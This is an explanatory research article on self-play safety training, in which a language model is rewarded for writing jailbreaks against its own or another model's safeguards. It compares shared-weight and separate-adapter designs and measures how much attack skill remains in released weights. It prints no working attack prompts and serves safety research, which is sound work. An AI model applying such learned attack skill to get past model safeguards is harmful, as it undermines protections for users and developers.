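# Does training a model to attack its own safeguards leave a usable attack skill behind?

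## What it means to train a model against its own safeguards

Adversarial-role training is a family of methods for making language models safer. One model, the attacker, earns a reward for writing inputs that get past the safeguards of another model, the defender. The defender earns a reward for answering those inputs safely and usefully. Developers use this training to improve the defender, which they then release. In some versions, however, a single model plays both roles, so the released model has practised breaking safeguards, including its own, and the training that made it safer may also have taught it to attack.

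Someone who could recover that skill could use it to find weaknesses in the model and perhaps in similar ones. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for such use and change the model if necessary. But anyone can download, run and retrain the parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies.

### Weights, rewards and attacks

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what text it produces. Training adjusts them, and fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. Fine-tuning for safety comes in two main forms, which *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) briefly contrasts. Supervised fine-tuning needs examples that pair a prompt with the reply the developer wants. Reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a way to score the model's replies, often a second model acting as judge.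 An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. An attacker can therefore be trained with a reward for successful attacks instead of written examples, and it can arrive at methods that no person showed it.

These safeguards are mostly learned behaviors. Refusal is the trained tendency to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets around it, for instance by rewording the request or presenting it as fiction. A prompt injection makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. A direct injection is text that a user types to override the developer's rules, while an indirect injection is placed in a web page, email or file that the model reads while doing a job for someone else. Attack skill here means the ability to write new jailbreaks or prompt injections that work.

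*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red teaming, the practice of probing a system as an adversary would, to American military simulations of the 1960s. Language models began doing part of this work in 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one model write half a million questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot while a classifier flagged the offensive replies. Simple prompting drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning drew them over 40% of the time. People still wrote many of the attacks, and in the same year Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 of them in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. At Meta, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, started an attacker and a target from the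 same 65-billion-parameter model and updated them in turn, which cut the target's rate of unsafe replies by up to 84.7% after four rounds. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), a single model alternated between attacker and defender in a word game meant to improve its reasoning. Late that year, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) described a separate red-teaming model that earned extra reward for attacks unlike its earlier ones. Self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other, reached safety training on a larger scale in 2025 with Self-RedTeam, a one-model system that Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. By July 2026, OpenAI was using as much computing power on GPT-Red, a self-play attacker, as on some of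 its largest reinforcement-learning runs.

### Four arrangements

What attack training leaves in a released model depends first of all on whose weights it changed.

OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, from the weights of an existing model, GPT-5.5. It used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, and released only GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), this separation keeps the malicious capabilities "out of the hands of adversarial actors". GPT-5.6 was rewarded for resisting GPT-Red's attacks, while the updates that rewarded successful attacks went into a different set of weights. Those weights still exist, and someone has to guard them. Separate attackers are not always meant to be kept secret, however. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) also train two models with no shared parameters, but they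 do so because they expect it to improve training. They present the attacker as a useful product, a general red-teaming agent that others can use against any model.

When the attacker and defender share weights, one model plays both roles, and a role instruction placed before the task determines which one it plays. Self-RedTeam works this way, as does the system in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In the latter, a judge scores each of the model's answers from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with the forbidden request). The system turns that score into two opposed rewards, so that whatever the attacking role gains, the defending role loses. Because both rewards update the same weights, the released weights contain whatever either role learned, and deleting the attacker's role instruction from the product does not change them. Developers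 accept this partly because they have only one model to train. Paulus and colleagues object that sharing weights can entangle the two objectives, with effects on both roles. The attacking role, for example, may pick up the defender's caution and decline to write attacks at all.

Two 2026 papers, *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues) and the later *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues), offer a compromise. They freeze the base model and give each role its own adapter, a small set of added parameters that a developer can attach or leave off. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns two thin matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and (say) 64 columns, and A, with 64 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with W + BA,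 with BA multiplied by a fixed scaling factor. B and A together hold about 524,000 numbers, roughly 3% as many as W. Removing the adapter restores the original computation exactly. The method can be practical for small groups. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender as rank-64 adapters, switching between them every ten steps, on one machine with four graphics processors.

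A developer who trains the attacker and defender as separate adapters can publish the base model with only the defender's adapter. The reward for attacking then hasn't changed any of the published weights. This holds only while the adapters stay separate, and a developer can also merge an adapter into the main weights by addition. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains only a defender, merges its adapter after every round. A developer who did the same with an attacker's adapter would publish weights that include the attack training.

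The oldest arrangement uses no trained attacker. A developer collects attacks that people or other programs have written and trains the model to resist them. *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, a recent case, takes attacks from five methods developed elsewhere, uses an automated grader to check which ones worked, and trains on the sixteen strongest for each pairing of method and forbidden behaviour. The model sees attacks but is never rewarded for writing them. GPT-5.6 is in much the same position with respect to GPT-Red's attacks, although GPT-Red is itself a trained attacker from the same developer. According to Wang and colleagues, training on collected attacks produces a rigid defence that fits the known patterns and fails against new ones, which is the main argument for letting a model generate attacks against itself.

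### What could be left behind

This training could have different lasting effects. The model might keep the skill of writing new attacks, or it might remember particular attacks and repeat them. Its refusals might also weaken, so that it helps more readily with harmful requests in general. Each effect can occur without the others, and a test for one can easily detect another by mistake.

The best evidence of attack skill is success on targets and goals that the training did not include. A high success rate in training is weak evidence, because reinforcement learning often settles on one trick. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, the attacker with the highest success rate, 40%, found one hypothetical question that reliably drew offensive replies and kept asking variations on it, so 78% of its questions contained the same word. It had learned a real weakness of one chatbot, but its success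 rate is little evidence that it could attack a chatbot without that weakness.

Remembered attacks are a smaller but real danger. When Perez and colleagues searched the chatbot's half-million replies for runs of thirteen consecutive words from its training data, they found 1,709 replies with such a run. In 821 of these, the passage occurred only once in the training corpus. But the chatbot had been trained to predict that text, while a defender is trained to produce good replies to attacks and has no particular reason to reproduce the attacks themselves. Memorisation is therefore more likely when the model wrote the attacks and was rewarded for them, as happens when attacker and defender share weights. Remembered attacks also become less useful as targets improve, and a model that had only memorised them could not look for replacements as a model with the attack skill could. One class of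 attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and, according to OpenAI, works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

A well-behaved model tends to refuse to write attacks. The standard Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters would not write them, so Paulus and colleagues used a version from which someone had removed the refusals. This solution is less attractive when the attacker and defender share weights, because the same model must later refuse. Training has to make it compliant under one role instruction and careful under the other, and some of the compliance could plausibly carry over into the defender role. Paulus and colleagues go further and argue in a footnote that a model able to write harmful attacks when suitably prompted "will necessarily be unsafe" as a defender.

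The ability to write successful attacks seems insufficient to make a model unsafe, since many capable models had that ability before anyone trained them to attack. In one test by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-5.5, given only a prompt, wrote attacks about as successful as those of human red-teamers. Liu and colleagues trained models to attack and defend with the same weights, and these models refused harmful requests more reliably after training than before on nearly every benchmark. The benchmarks tested the models as defenders, so the results are evidence against a general weakening of refusals but don't show what the models would do when instructed to attack.

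Refusals can also hide the skill, because a model that can write excellent attacks may decline to do so when asked. A tester who records only the refusal will report that the model has no skill. Testers therefore need elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it has but does not show by default. The reverse mistake is to remove a model's refusals, see it produce hundreds of clumsy attacks, and call that a dangerous ability.

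### Residual skill

Even a clean measurement of attack skill in a finished model cannot show where the skill came from. Capable models know a great deal about persuasion, about computer security and about how other models behave, and they can apply it to attacks with no special training, as GPT-5.5 did. The quantity of interest is a difference. Residual skill is the finished model's attack skill minus that of the same model before adversarial-role training, at equal access and effort:

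R = S(after) − S(before)

S is usually an attack success rate against a fixed set of targets. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 100 scenarios after training. If it succeeded in 28 before, training added two percentage points; if it succeeded in 5, training added 25. Testing only the finished model would not distinguish these cases, and a developer deciding whether to change its training method would want to know which applied.

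The condition about effort matters in this definition because a model's measured attack skill depends on how many attempts it gets. In one of their experiments, Wallace and colleagues count a scenario as broken if at least one attack succeeds. That rule is sensible for security, but it makes the success rate rise with the number of attempts. An attacker with a 5% chance on each independent attempt breaks 5% of scenarios with one attempt and about 92% with fifty (1 − 0.95^50). If the trained model gets fifty attempts and the untrained one gets one, the comparison can therefore show a large residual skill where there is none. Both versions also need the same access to the target, since an attacker that can query it, read its replies and revise has a much easier job than one that must submit blind. Elicitation must be equally thorough too. If the starting model refuses to write attacks and the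 finished one has learned to comply, the difference between their scores mixes a change in willingness with a change in ability.

GPT-Red offers a natural comparison of this kind, since it began as GPT-5.5 and Wallace and colleagues tested the two side by side. But GPT-5.5 had already faced machine-written attacks as a defender, because OpenAI had been using precursors of GPT-Red in training its production models since GPT-5.2. Any attack skill GPT-5.5 gained from that training is part of the baseline, so subtracting the baseline leaves that skill out of the measured gain.

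## How one model learns to attack and defend at once

Self-RedTeam is the most fully described system with shared weights and the point of comparison for several later designs. Liu and colleagues applied it to five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A typical run took two to four hours on four GPUs, so a small laboratory could repeat it.

### One round of the game

A round starts from a seed, which is a plain request with no disguise. Liu and colleagues drew 26,000 seeds from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, half of them harmful and half benign. The benign seeds imitate the form of harmful ones: one example pairs a request for a program that deletes government files with a request for a program that reads public ones. Half of the seeds of each kind go straight to the defender. The rest go through the attacker first, in five steps:

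1. The model receives the seed together with the attacker's role instruction. For a harmful seed, the instruction asks for a new version that keeps the harmful purpose and is more likely to get past a model's safeguards. For a benign seed, it asks for a version that looks suspicious but is still innocent.
2. The model reasons in private and then writes the new prompt. Only the prompt goes on to the next step.
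3. The same model, with the same weights, receives this prompt under the defender's role instruction. It sees neither the seed nor the attacker's reasoning. It also reasons in private, and then answers.
4. A judge, the 7-billion-parameter classifier WildGuard, decides whether the new prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. The training program turns these three labels into a reward for each role and updates the shared weights with both rewards.

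The benign seeds are there because a defender that met only harmful prompts could win every round by refusing.

### What each role earns

In its idealised form, the game has one score, which the attacker tries to lower and the defender tries to raise:

min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[ r(y_A, y_D) ]

Here π_A and π_D are the attacker's and defender's policies, meaning the probability that each role writes any given text. The attacker's prompt is y_A, the defender's answer is y_D, and r is a score between −1 and 1 that is negative for unsafe answers. E is the average over many rounds.

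In the actual training, the score has two terms. The defender gains r_harm if its answer is harmless and loses r_harm if it is harmful. It also gains r_refusal for refusing a prompt the judge labels harmful or answering one the judge labels harmless, and loses r_refusal for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of both terms.

Two more reward terms are separate from the contest between attacker and defender. Each role gets a small reward for keeping its reasoning and answer in the required format, and a small penalty if it doesn't. The attacker also gets a revision reward if the judge gives the new prompt the same label as the seed, harmful or benign, and an equal penalty if not.

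Suppose that the seed is harmful and that r_harm and r_refusal both equal 1. Before the format and revision terms, the possible results include these:

| New prompt, according to the judge | Defender's answer | Harm term | Refusal term | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
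| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless, not a refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

A flat refusal of a harmful prompt earns the defender more than a safe and helpful redirection. If the judge classifies the new prompt as harmless, the attacker also loses the revision reward, even if the answer is harmful. The attacker therefore earns most from prompts that mislead the defender but not the judge. This training may build a narrower skill than deceiving safeguards in general, since a separate classifier could still recognise many of the attacks.

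### How opposite rewards update the same weights

An output's advantage starts as its reward, minus a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. The training algorithm makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Before each update, the program rescales the advantages separately for each role:

normalised advantage = (advantage − the role's mean) ÷ the role's standard deviation

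A small example shows why the separation matters. Suppose the model plays ten rounds with harmful seeds, refuses nine times and gives one harmful answer. With the values above, the attacker earns −2 nine times and +2 once, and the defender earns the reverse. If the program pooled all twenty rewards, their mean would be 0 and their standard deviation 2. The nine failed attacks would then count −1 each, and the successful attack and the nine refusals +1 each. The update would mostly make the model less likely to repeat what it wrote as attacker and more likely to repeat what it wrote as defender, and would depend little on which attacks were better.

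With separate normalisation, the attacker's mean is −1.6 and its standard deviation is 1.2. Each failed attack now counts about −0.33, and the successful one counts +3. Each of the defender's nine refusals counts about +0.33, and its one failure counts −3. Each role learns from its own unusual results. Liu and colleagues found separate normalisation critical for a single model to learn from both rewards.

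Separate normalisation also keeps the attacker learning when most of its attacks fail. If one attack in a hundred succeeded, its normalised score would be about +10. As the defender improves, fewer attacks succeed, but each success changes the shared weights more.

Training on these rewards alone makes the model worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed in supervised training on 30,000 of the original model's replies to harmless prompts, which brought the score to 38.1%.

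### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies at which neither role could do better by changing its policy alone. If the two roles reach such an equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe:

r(y_A, π_D*(y_A)) ≥ 0 for every y_A

The theorem assumes that an unsafe answer scores −1, a safe answer scores at least 0, and a bare refusal, which is safe but of little use, scores exactly 0. Suppose some prompt drew an unsafe answer at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1. But the defender could then raise the score to 0 by refusing everything. Since one role could still improve, the pair was not at equilibrium.

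The theorem describes an endpoint but doesn't show that training reaches it. The reward used in training also differs from the one in the theorem. In the table above, refusing a harmful prompt earns 2 instead of 0. This doesn't affect the proof, which only requires that refusal never score below 0. The last row is more of a problem, because a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge misclassified as harmless also scores 0, so a score of 0 no longer implies a safe answer. Setting r_harm higher than r_refusal would fix this.

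Another objection, from Wen, He and colleagues (2026) in *MAGIC*, is that the guarantee holds only on average. The proof treats a language model's answer to a given prompt as fixed, but the model picks its words partly at random. Suppose the average score at an equilibrium is 0, and there is a prompt the attacker never uses. The defender might answer that prompt excellently (+1) half the time and unsafely (−1) the other half. The attacker would gain nothing by switching to that prompt, and the defender loses nothing on a prompt it never receives, so the equilibrium stands. Wen and colleagues use a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give its best answer to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Under that condition, every answer the defender has any chance of giving is safe.

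Both versions of the guarantee concern only the harm in the defender's own answers. No other model appears in the game, so neither version limits how well the same weights could attack another model. At equilibrium the attacker cannot draw an unsafe answer from this defender, perhaps because the defender has become very strong, but the same attacker could still succeed often against a weaker one. The guarantee also assumes that the weights are running under the defender's role instruction, which anyone who holds the weights can replace.

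### What the defender gains

The defensive results are good, though not all of the improvement comes from self-play. Liu and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer. On the disguised harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, this rate fell from 74.2% to 37.2% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 67.5% to 21.4% for the Llama model. Across all the benchmarks of harmful requests, the average relative improvement was between 33% and 45% for the four models that started with ordinary safety training. Three automated attack methods that adapt to their target also succeeded less often against the trained Qwen models.

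The more telling comparison is with a model trained only as a defender, on a fixed set of prompts. With the supervised examples added in both cases, the 14-billion-parameter model answered 50.5% of the disguised WildJailbreak prompts harmfully after defender-only training and 37.2% after self-play. On disguised prompts from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the rates were 8.4% and 6.4%. On a set of well-known, user-circulated jailbreaks, they were 10.4% and 10.6%. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, self-play again helped on WildJailbreak (56.6% after defender-only training, 48.9% after self-play) but made no real difference on HarmBench (15.9% and 16.1%). The training seeds also came from WildJailbreak, so self-play's most consistent advantage is on the material closest to its training.

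Self-play without the supervised examples took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training but needed no additional memory. Saving memory is one of two reasons Liu and colleagues give for using a single model. The other is that a model attacking itself should find its own blind spots rather than another system's.

### Do the two roles' updates collide?

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues argue that sharing weights undermines the contest. They write the combined update as

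∇J_D + ∇J_A = E[ r(y_A, y_D) · ( ∇log π(y_D | y_A) − ∇log π(y_A) ) ]

J_D and J_A are the average rewards of the defender and the attacker, and π is the single policy that plays both roles. ∇log π(y) is the change in the weights that makes the model more likely to write the text y. Each role's gradient here includes this term only for the text that role wrote.

When the defender resists an attack, r is positive, and the update makes the safe answer more likely and the failed attack less likely. According to La Malfa and colleagues, the model then learns to avoid prompts it already handles well, and becomes consistent with itself without discovering stronger attacks. When an attack succeeds, r is negative, and the update makes the attack more likely and the unsafe answer less likely. Because both changes affect the same weights, La Malfa and colleagues expect them to conflict and leave the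 model at a compromise where it performs both roles worse than it could.

Neither case is a contradiction in itself, because a model can become more likely to write an attack under one instruction and less likely to fall for it under another. La Malfa and colleagues leave the role instructions out of their formula for simplicity, but those instructions could allow a large network to keep the two behaviours separate.

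How much the roles interfere depends on the angle between their gradients. Call these gradients g_D and g_A, and let η be the size of a training step. A step that improves the defender changes the attacker's average reward by approximately

−η‖g_D‖² + η⟨g_A, g_D⟩

With or without shared weights, the attacker suffers the first loss because its opponent has improved. Sharing weights adds the inner product ⟨g_A, g_D⟩. If it is negative, training the defender also makes the model worse at writing attacks. If it is close to zero, the roles hardly affect each other, and if it is positive, learning to defend helps the model attack. The algebra alone doesn't determine which of these happens. Liu and colleagues saw one sign of interference when their Llama model sometimes refused to write attacks, but the Qwen models almost never did.

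La Malfa and colleagues have a separate objection to the theorem. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer can score above 0. A defender that refuses everything scores 0 and cannot improve, and the attacker cannot push its score below 0. The pair is therefore an equilibrium, and the defender is safe but useless. A defender that answers every harmless prompt perfectly and every harmful one safely can also be part of an equilibrium with a score of 0, so knowing that training reached equilibrium is not enough to tell which kind of defender it produced.

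Self-RedTeam partly guards against training a defender that refuses too much. A quarter of the prompts are benign seeds that reach the defender unaltered, and the defender loses reward for refusing them. After training, the Qwen models still answered about 97% of disguised but harmless prompts. But when Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning and the supervised examples, the share of these prompts that the Llama model answered fell from 98.4% to 52.8%.

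### One adapter for each role

As a remedy, La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the base model and trains a separate adapter for each role. In each round, the model writes a prompt with the attacker's adapter attached, then answers it with the defender's. Each role's reward changes only that role's adapter, so the two gradients share no weights and the inner product in the formula above disappears. The roles still influence each other through the prompts and answers they exchange.

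The adapters act on the main weight matrices in every layer, both those that relate words to one another and those that process each word's representation. The largest version adds about 250 million parameters, or roughly 2%, to a 14-billion-parameter model and takes five hours to train on three graphics processors. Training can be unstable, and some adapters collapsed and produced nonsense, typically a long row of exclamation marks.

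La Malfa and colleagues compared their defenders with Self-RedTeam's on the same benchmarks. Their rates differ from those of Liu and colleagues even for the same untrained models, so rates can be safely compared only within one paper. At 3 billion parameters, separate adapters did much better than Self-RedTeam. Disguised WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 72.1% of the time with separate adapters and 88.5% with Self-RedTeam, while disguised HarmBench prompts succeeded 8.8% and 15.6% of the time. At 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam did better, with success rates of 66.1% on WildJailbreak and 5.6% on HarmBench, compared with 70.6% and 9.3% for separate adapters.

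If conflicting gradients were the main problem, separating them should help at every model size. The reversal may occur because larger models have enough capacity to keep the roles apart without help, or because small adapters cannot match full retraining in a large model. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it changes both the separation of the roles and the number of trainable parameters.

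The attackers with their own adapters also wrote more successful attacks than Self-RedTeam's did, which fits the claim that sharing weights weakens the attacker. But an attacker that shares weights could still be better at attacking than the model was before training.

### Where the attacker's reward goes in other designs

Safety Self-Play, the system in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, uses the same weights for the attacker and the defender, as Self-RedTeam does. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), MAGIC (Wen and colleagues) and AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) train the attacker as a separate model. Each paper's training procedure shows which weights the reward for attacking changes.

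| System | Source | What plays the attacker | Does the attacker's reward change the defender's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Liu and colleagues | The defender's own weights | Yes |
| Safety Self-Play | *Be Your Own Red Teamer* | The defender's own weights | Yes |
| Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play | La Malfa and colleagues | A separate adapter on the same frozen base | No, while the adapters stay separate |
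| TriPlay-RL | Tan and colleagues | A separate model | No |
| MAGIC | Wen and colleagues | A separate model | No |
| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | A separate model | No |

For Self-RedTeam this is already a practical matter, since Wen and colleagues ran their comparisons on Qwen checkpoints that its developers had put online.

Safety Self-Play adds the attack and defence rewards in one objective, and its algorithm returns a single model. During training, the program stores the harmful goal whenever an attack fails and the attack whenever a defence fails. It later replays these cases, prioritising those with the lowest rewards and the fewest replays, and drops a case once the model handles it well. The shared weights therefore get extra training on the goals for which the model could not yet write a working attack.

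The same paper has evidence against the collision argument, at least for the defender. Six attack methods succeeded between 4.9% and 7.1% of the time against the Qwen2.5 defender without the unified model, and between 1.3% and 3.0% of the time with it.

The third role in TriPlay-RL is an evaluator, which learns to judge the answers. Training updates only one of the three models in each phase. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful. This matches the assumption in Liu and colleagues' theorem more closely than Self-RedTeam's own reward does. The attacker is rewarded for success against several families of models and penalized for attacks that resemble its earlier ones. Tan and colleagues thus train the attacker directly in the general skill that would be most worrying in a released model, but they never use the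 attacker's reward to update the defender's weights.

MAGIC's attacker first gets supervised training on written attacks paired with reasoning from another model. The defender and attacker then take turns training, defender first, while the other stays frozen. The defender starts from the original model and receives neither the supervised attack training nor the attacker's reward. On disguised prompts from the WildGuard test set, MAGIC reduced the attack success rate against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 36.5% to 2.3%, compared with 25.5% for Self-RedTeam. Wen and colleagues attribute Self-RedTeam's weaker result to conflicting gradients, but the two systems also differ in their judges, their data and how the attacker was prepared.

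AdvGame updates the attacker and defender at the same time, each with its own objective. Their rewards are not exact opposites because, as Paulus and colleagues point out, an attacker in a strictly opposed game could win by making the defender produce gibberish. In AdvGame, the attacker succeeds only if the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A judge compares two answers and picks the better one, rather than scoring each answer separately.

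One version of AdvGame comes close to isolating the effect of sharing weights. It uses the same kind of scored rewards as Self-RedTeam and differs mainly in having separate models and rewards that are not opposed. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this version reached 14.9% on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, compared with 16.8% and 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. The full method, which adds paired comparisons and generates training examples with a smoothed copy of each model, reached 4.7% and 8.5%. Most of AdvGame's advantage on HarmBench therefore comes from changes unrelated to sharing weights.

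Paulus and colleagues also tried an attacker that learned only to write in the correct format and earned no reward for successful attacks. Compared with the full method, the defender's failure rates rose from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench, from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and from 10.3% to 15.0% on the set of circulated jailbreaks. The original model's rates were 31.6%, 69.6% and 36.3%, so the defender kept between 82% and 99% of the improvement. Wen and colleagues froze their attacker after its supervised training. Their defender resisted WildJailbreak attacks better than in the full method (12.7% against 19.8%), but it answered only 81.2% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, against 94.5%. In both experiments, rewarding the attacker improved the finished defender, but the defender gained most of its resistance to attack without that reward.

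## What has been measured of the attack skill

Experiments on adversarial-role training mostly test the defender, since that is the model developers want to use. No published study appears to have taken a model that attacks and defends with the same weights and compared its attack success after training with that of its starting model. Several experiments have measured part of what this comparison requires.

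### How varied and surprising the attacks are

Liu and colleagues studied the variety of Self-RedTeam's attacks in some detail. They collected about 250 attacks from Self-RedTeam and about as many from an attacker-only model, which they had trained against a defender that never changed. Both models were near the end of training and worked from the same seeds. GPT-4o then assigned each attack to one of 35 known tactics. If pᵢ is the share of attacks that use tactic i, the entropy H and the effective number of strategies are

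H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, effective number = 2^H

A model that always used one tactic would score 1, and one that used four equally often would score 4. The attacker-only model scored 1.9, with 86.3% of its attacks using the same tactic. Self-RedTeam scored 4.6, and its most common tactic made up 29.8% of its attacks. Five tactics, still a small part of the list, account for about 99% of Self-RedTeam's attacks.

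Liu and colleagues also measured how much the attacks differ in meaning, and found Self-RedTeam's attacks 17.8% more diverse than those of a model trained only to attack. But self-play raised the diversity score only about 4% over that of an untrained attacker (a version of Llama 3.1 without refusals), from 0.832 to 0.866. Much of self-play's advantage may therefore come from avoiding the loss of diversity that attacker-only training causes.

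Their third measure is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a particular model. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) w₁ to w_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | the tokens before wᵢ) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The untrained model's perplexity was 20.00 on attacks from plain self-play and 24.74 on attacks from self-play with supervised examples. Liu and colleagues compare these with a figure of 8.62, which they attribute to the attacker-only model in the main text but to the untrained model in the appendix table.

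The meaning of the comparison depends on which model wrote the attacks that scored 8.62. A model usually assigns high probability to its own text, so if the untrained model wrote them, almost any further training would have produced more surprising attacks. If the attacker-only model wrote them, the comparison is more informative, because it would mean that self-play moved the attacker further from its original behavior than ordinary attack training did.

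Variety and surprise do not measure success, since a model that printed random words would score very well on both and persuade no one. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), variety fell as success rose. The average distance between attacks aimed at the same forbidden behaviour fell from 0.211 before training to 0.109 after training alongside a changing defender, while the success rate of the training attacks rose to between 57% and 65%. A run with half-size training steps kept more variety (0.151), but its success rate reached only 25% to 35%.

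That experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that a changing defender keeps an attacker varied. Training against a frozen defender reduced the distance to 0.108, almost the same as training against a changing one, though each setup was run only once. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, argue that attackers trained alongside defenders tend to settle on a few successful kinds of rewriting. They think rewarding varied wording doesn't help much, because an attacker can reword the same strategy indefinitely. Instead, they reward the attacker for covering more cells in a grid of 12 categories of harm by 10 styles of attack.

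### Refusals in the attacker's role

Liu and colleagues measured how often the attacking role refuses by sampling between 3,000 and 5,000 of its outputs for each of their five models and having another language model identify the refusals. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model refused in 25.27% of outputs (1,144 of 4,527), while the three Qwen models refused in at most 0.11%.

These refusals reduce any measured success rate, because a refused attack counts as a failure:

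measured success = (1 − share refused) × success rate of the attacks written

If a model refuses a quarter of its assignments and succeeds with 20% of the attacks it does write, its measured success rate is 15%. Removing the refusals might raise that rate to 20% without teaching the model anything about attacking.

Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama's general tendency to refuse too much. This is plausible because Wen and colleagues found that the same Llama model often refused to rewrite harmful requests before any attack training. But neither group gives a refusal rate for the untrained model in Self-RedTeam's attacking role, so 25.27% could be an increase or a decrease.

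After self-play, the version of Llama without refusals refused 7.21% of its attacking assignments. Liu and colleagues take the drop from 25.27% to 7.21% as a sign that training partly overcomes the original model's caution, but the two figures come from models with different starting points. The version without refusals declined 1.4% of the toxic requests in one benchmark before self-play and 84.6% afterwards. Its refusals as an attacker may therefore come from caution it learned as a defender.

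The behaviour also varies between copies of the same system. Liu and colleagues describe two Llama checkpoints (saved states of a model) trained on prompts drawn with the same random seed. At step 200, one had begun refusing to write attacks and the other had not. A developer who tested only the refusing checkpoint could easily underestimate what this kind of training leaves behind.

### How often the attacks work

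Success rates during self-play are a poor guide to the attacker's skill because the target keeps changing, so a useful test needs a fixed target. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success declined as the defender improved, which could happen even if the attacker was improving too.

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues gave finished Self-RedTeam models 100 harmful requests and asked them to write an attack for each. They did the same with their own attackers, which have separate adapters. The main target was the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size, before any self-play. They also tested each method's attackers against the other method's defenders. GPT-5.4 judged the answers and counted an attack as successful only if the target gave substantive harmful assistance.

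With 100 requests, chance has a considerable effect on each rate, so the table includes 95% intervals calculated with Wilson's method.

| Attacker | Target | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Ordinary Qwen | 18% (12–27%) | 9% (5–16%) |
| Separate adapter | Ordinary Qwen | 35% (26–45%) | 24% (17–33%) |
| Self-RedTeam | Defender with separate adapter | 6% (3–12%) | 6% (3–12%) |
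| Separate adapter | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% (11–26%) | 18% (12–27%) |

The attackers with separate adapters did better than ordinary Qwen by 17 percentage points at the smaller size and 15 at the larger. If the samples are treated as independent, the 95% intervals are about 5 to 29 points and about 5 to 25 points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of requests. The intervals don't account for differences between training runs or mistakes by the judge.

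Conflicting updates may explain some of this difference, but part of it arises because Self-RedTeam's models often wrote weak attacks or none at all. La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare the attacks. In that comparison, the smaller Self-RedTeam model often wrote advice on how to improve a prompt instead of an attack. The larger model usually wrote a coherent attack, but it was often short and made its purpose too obvious. Self-RedTeam's attacks averaged 59 tokens at the smaller size and 90 at the larger, compared with 233 and 251 for the attackers with separate adapters.

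The matches between the two methods are harder to interpret because both the attacker and the defender change. They do show a limit to what self-play taught the defenders. Self-RedTeam's defenders had trained against their own attacks, but attackers of the same size trained with a different method still got past them about one time in six.

None of these experiments included an untrained Qwen model as the attacker. Without that baseline, the 9% success rate of the larger Self-RedTeam model could reflect a gain, a loss or no change.

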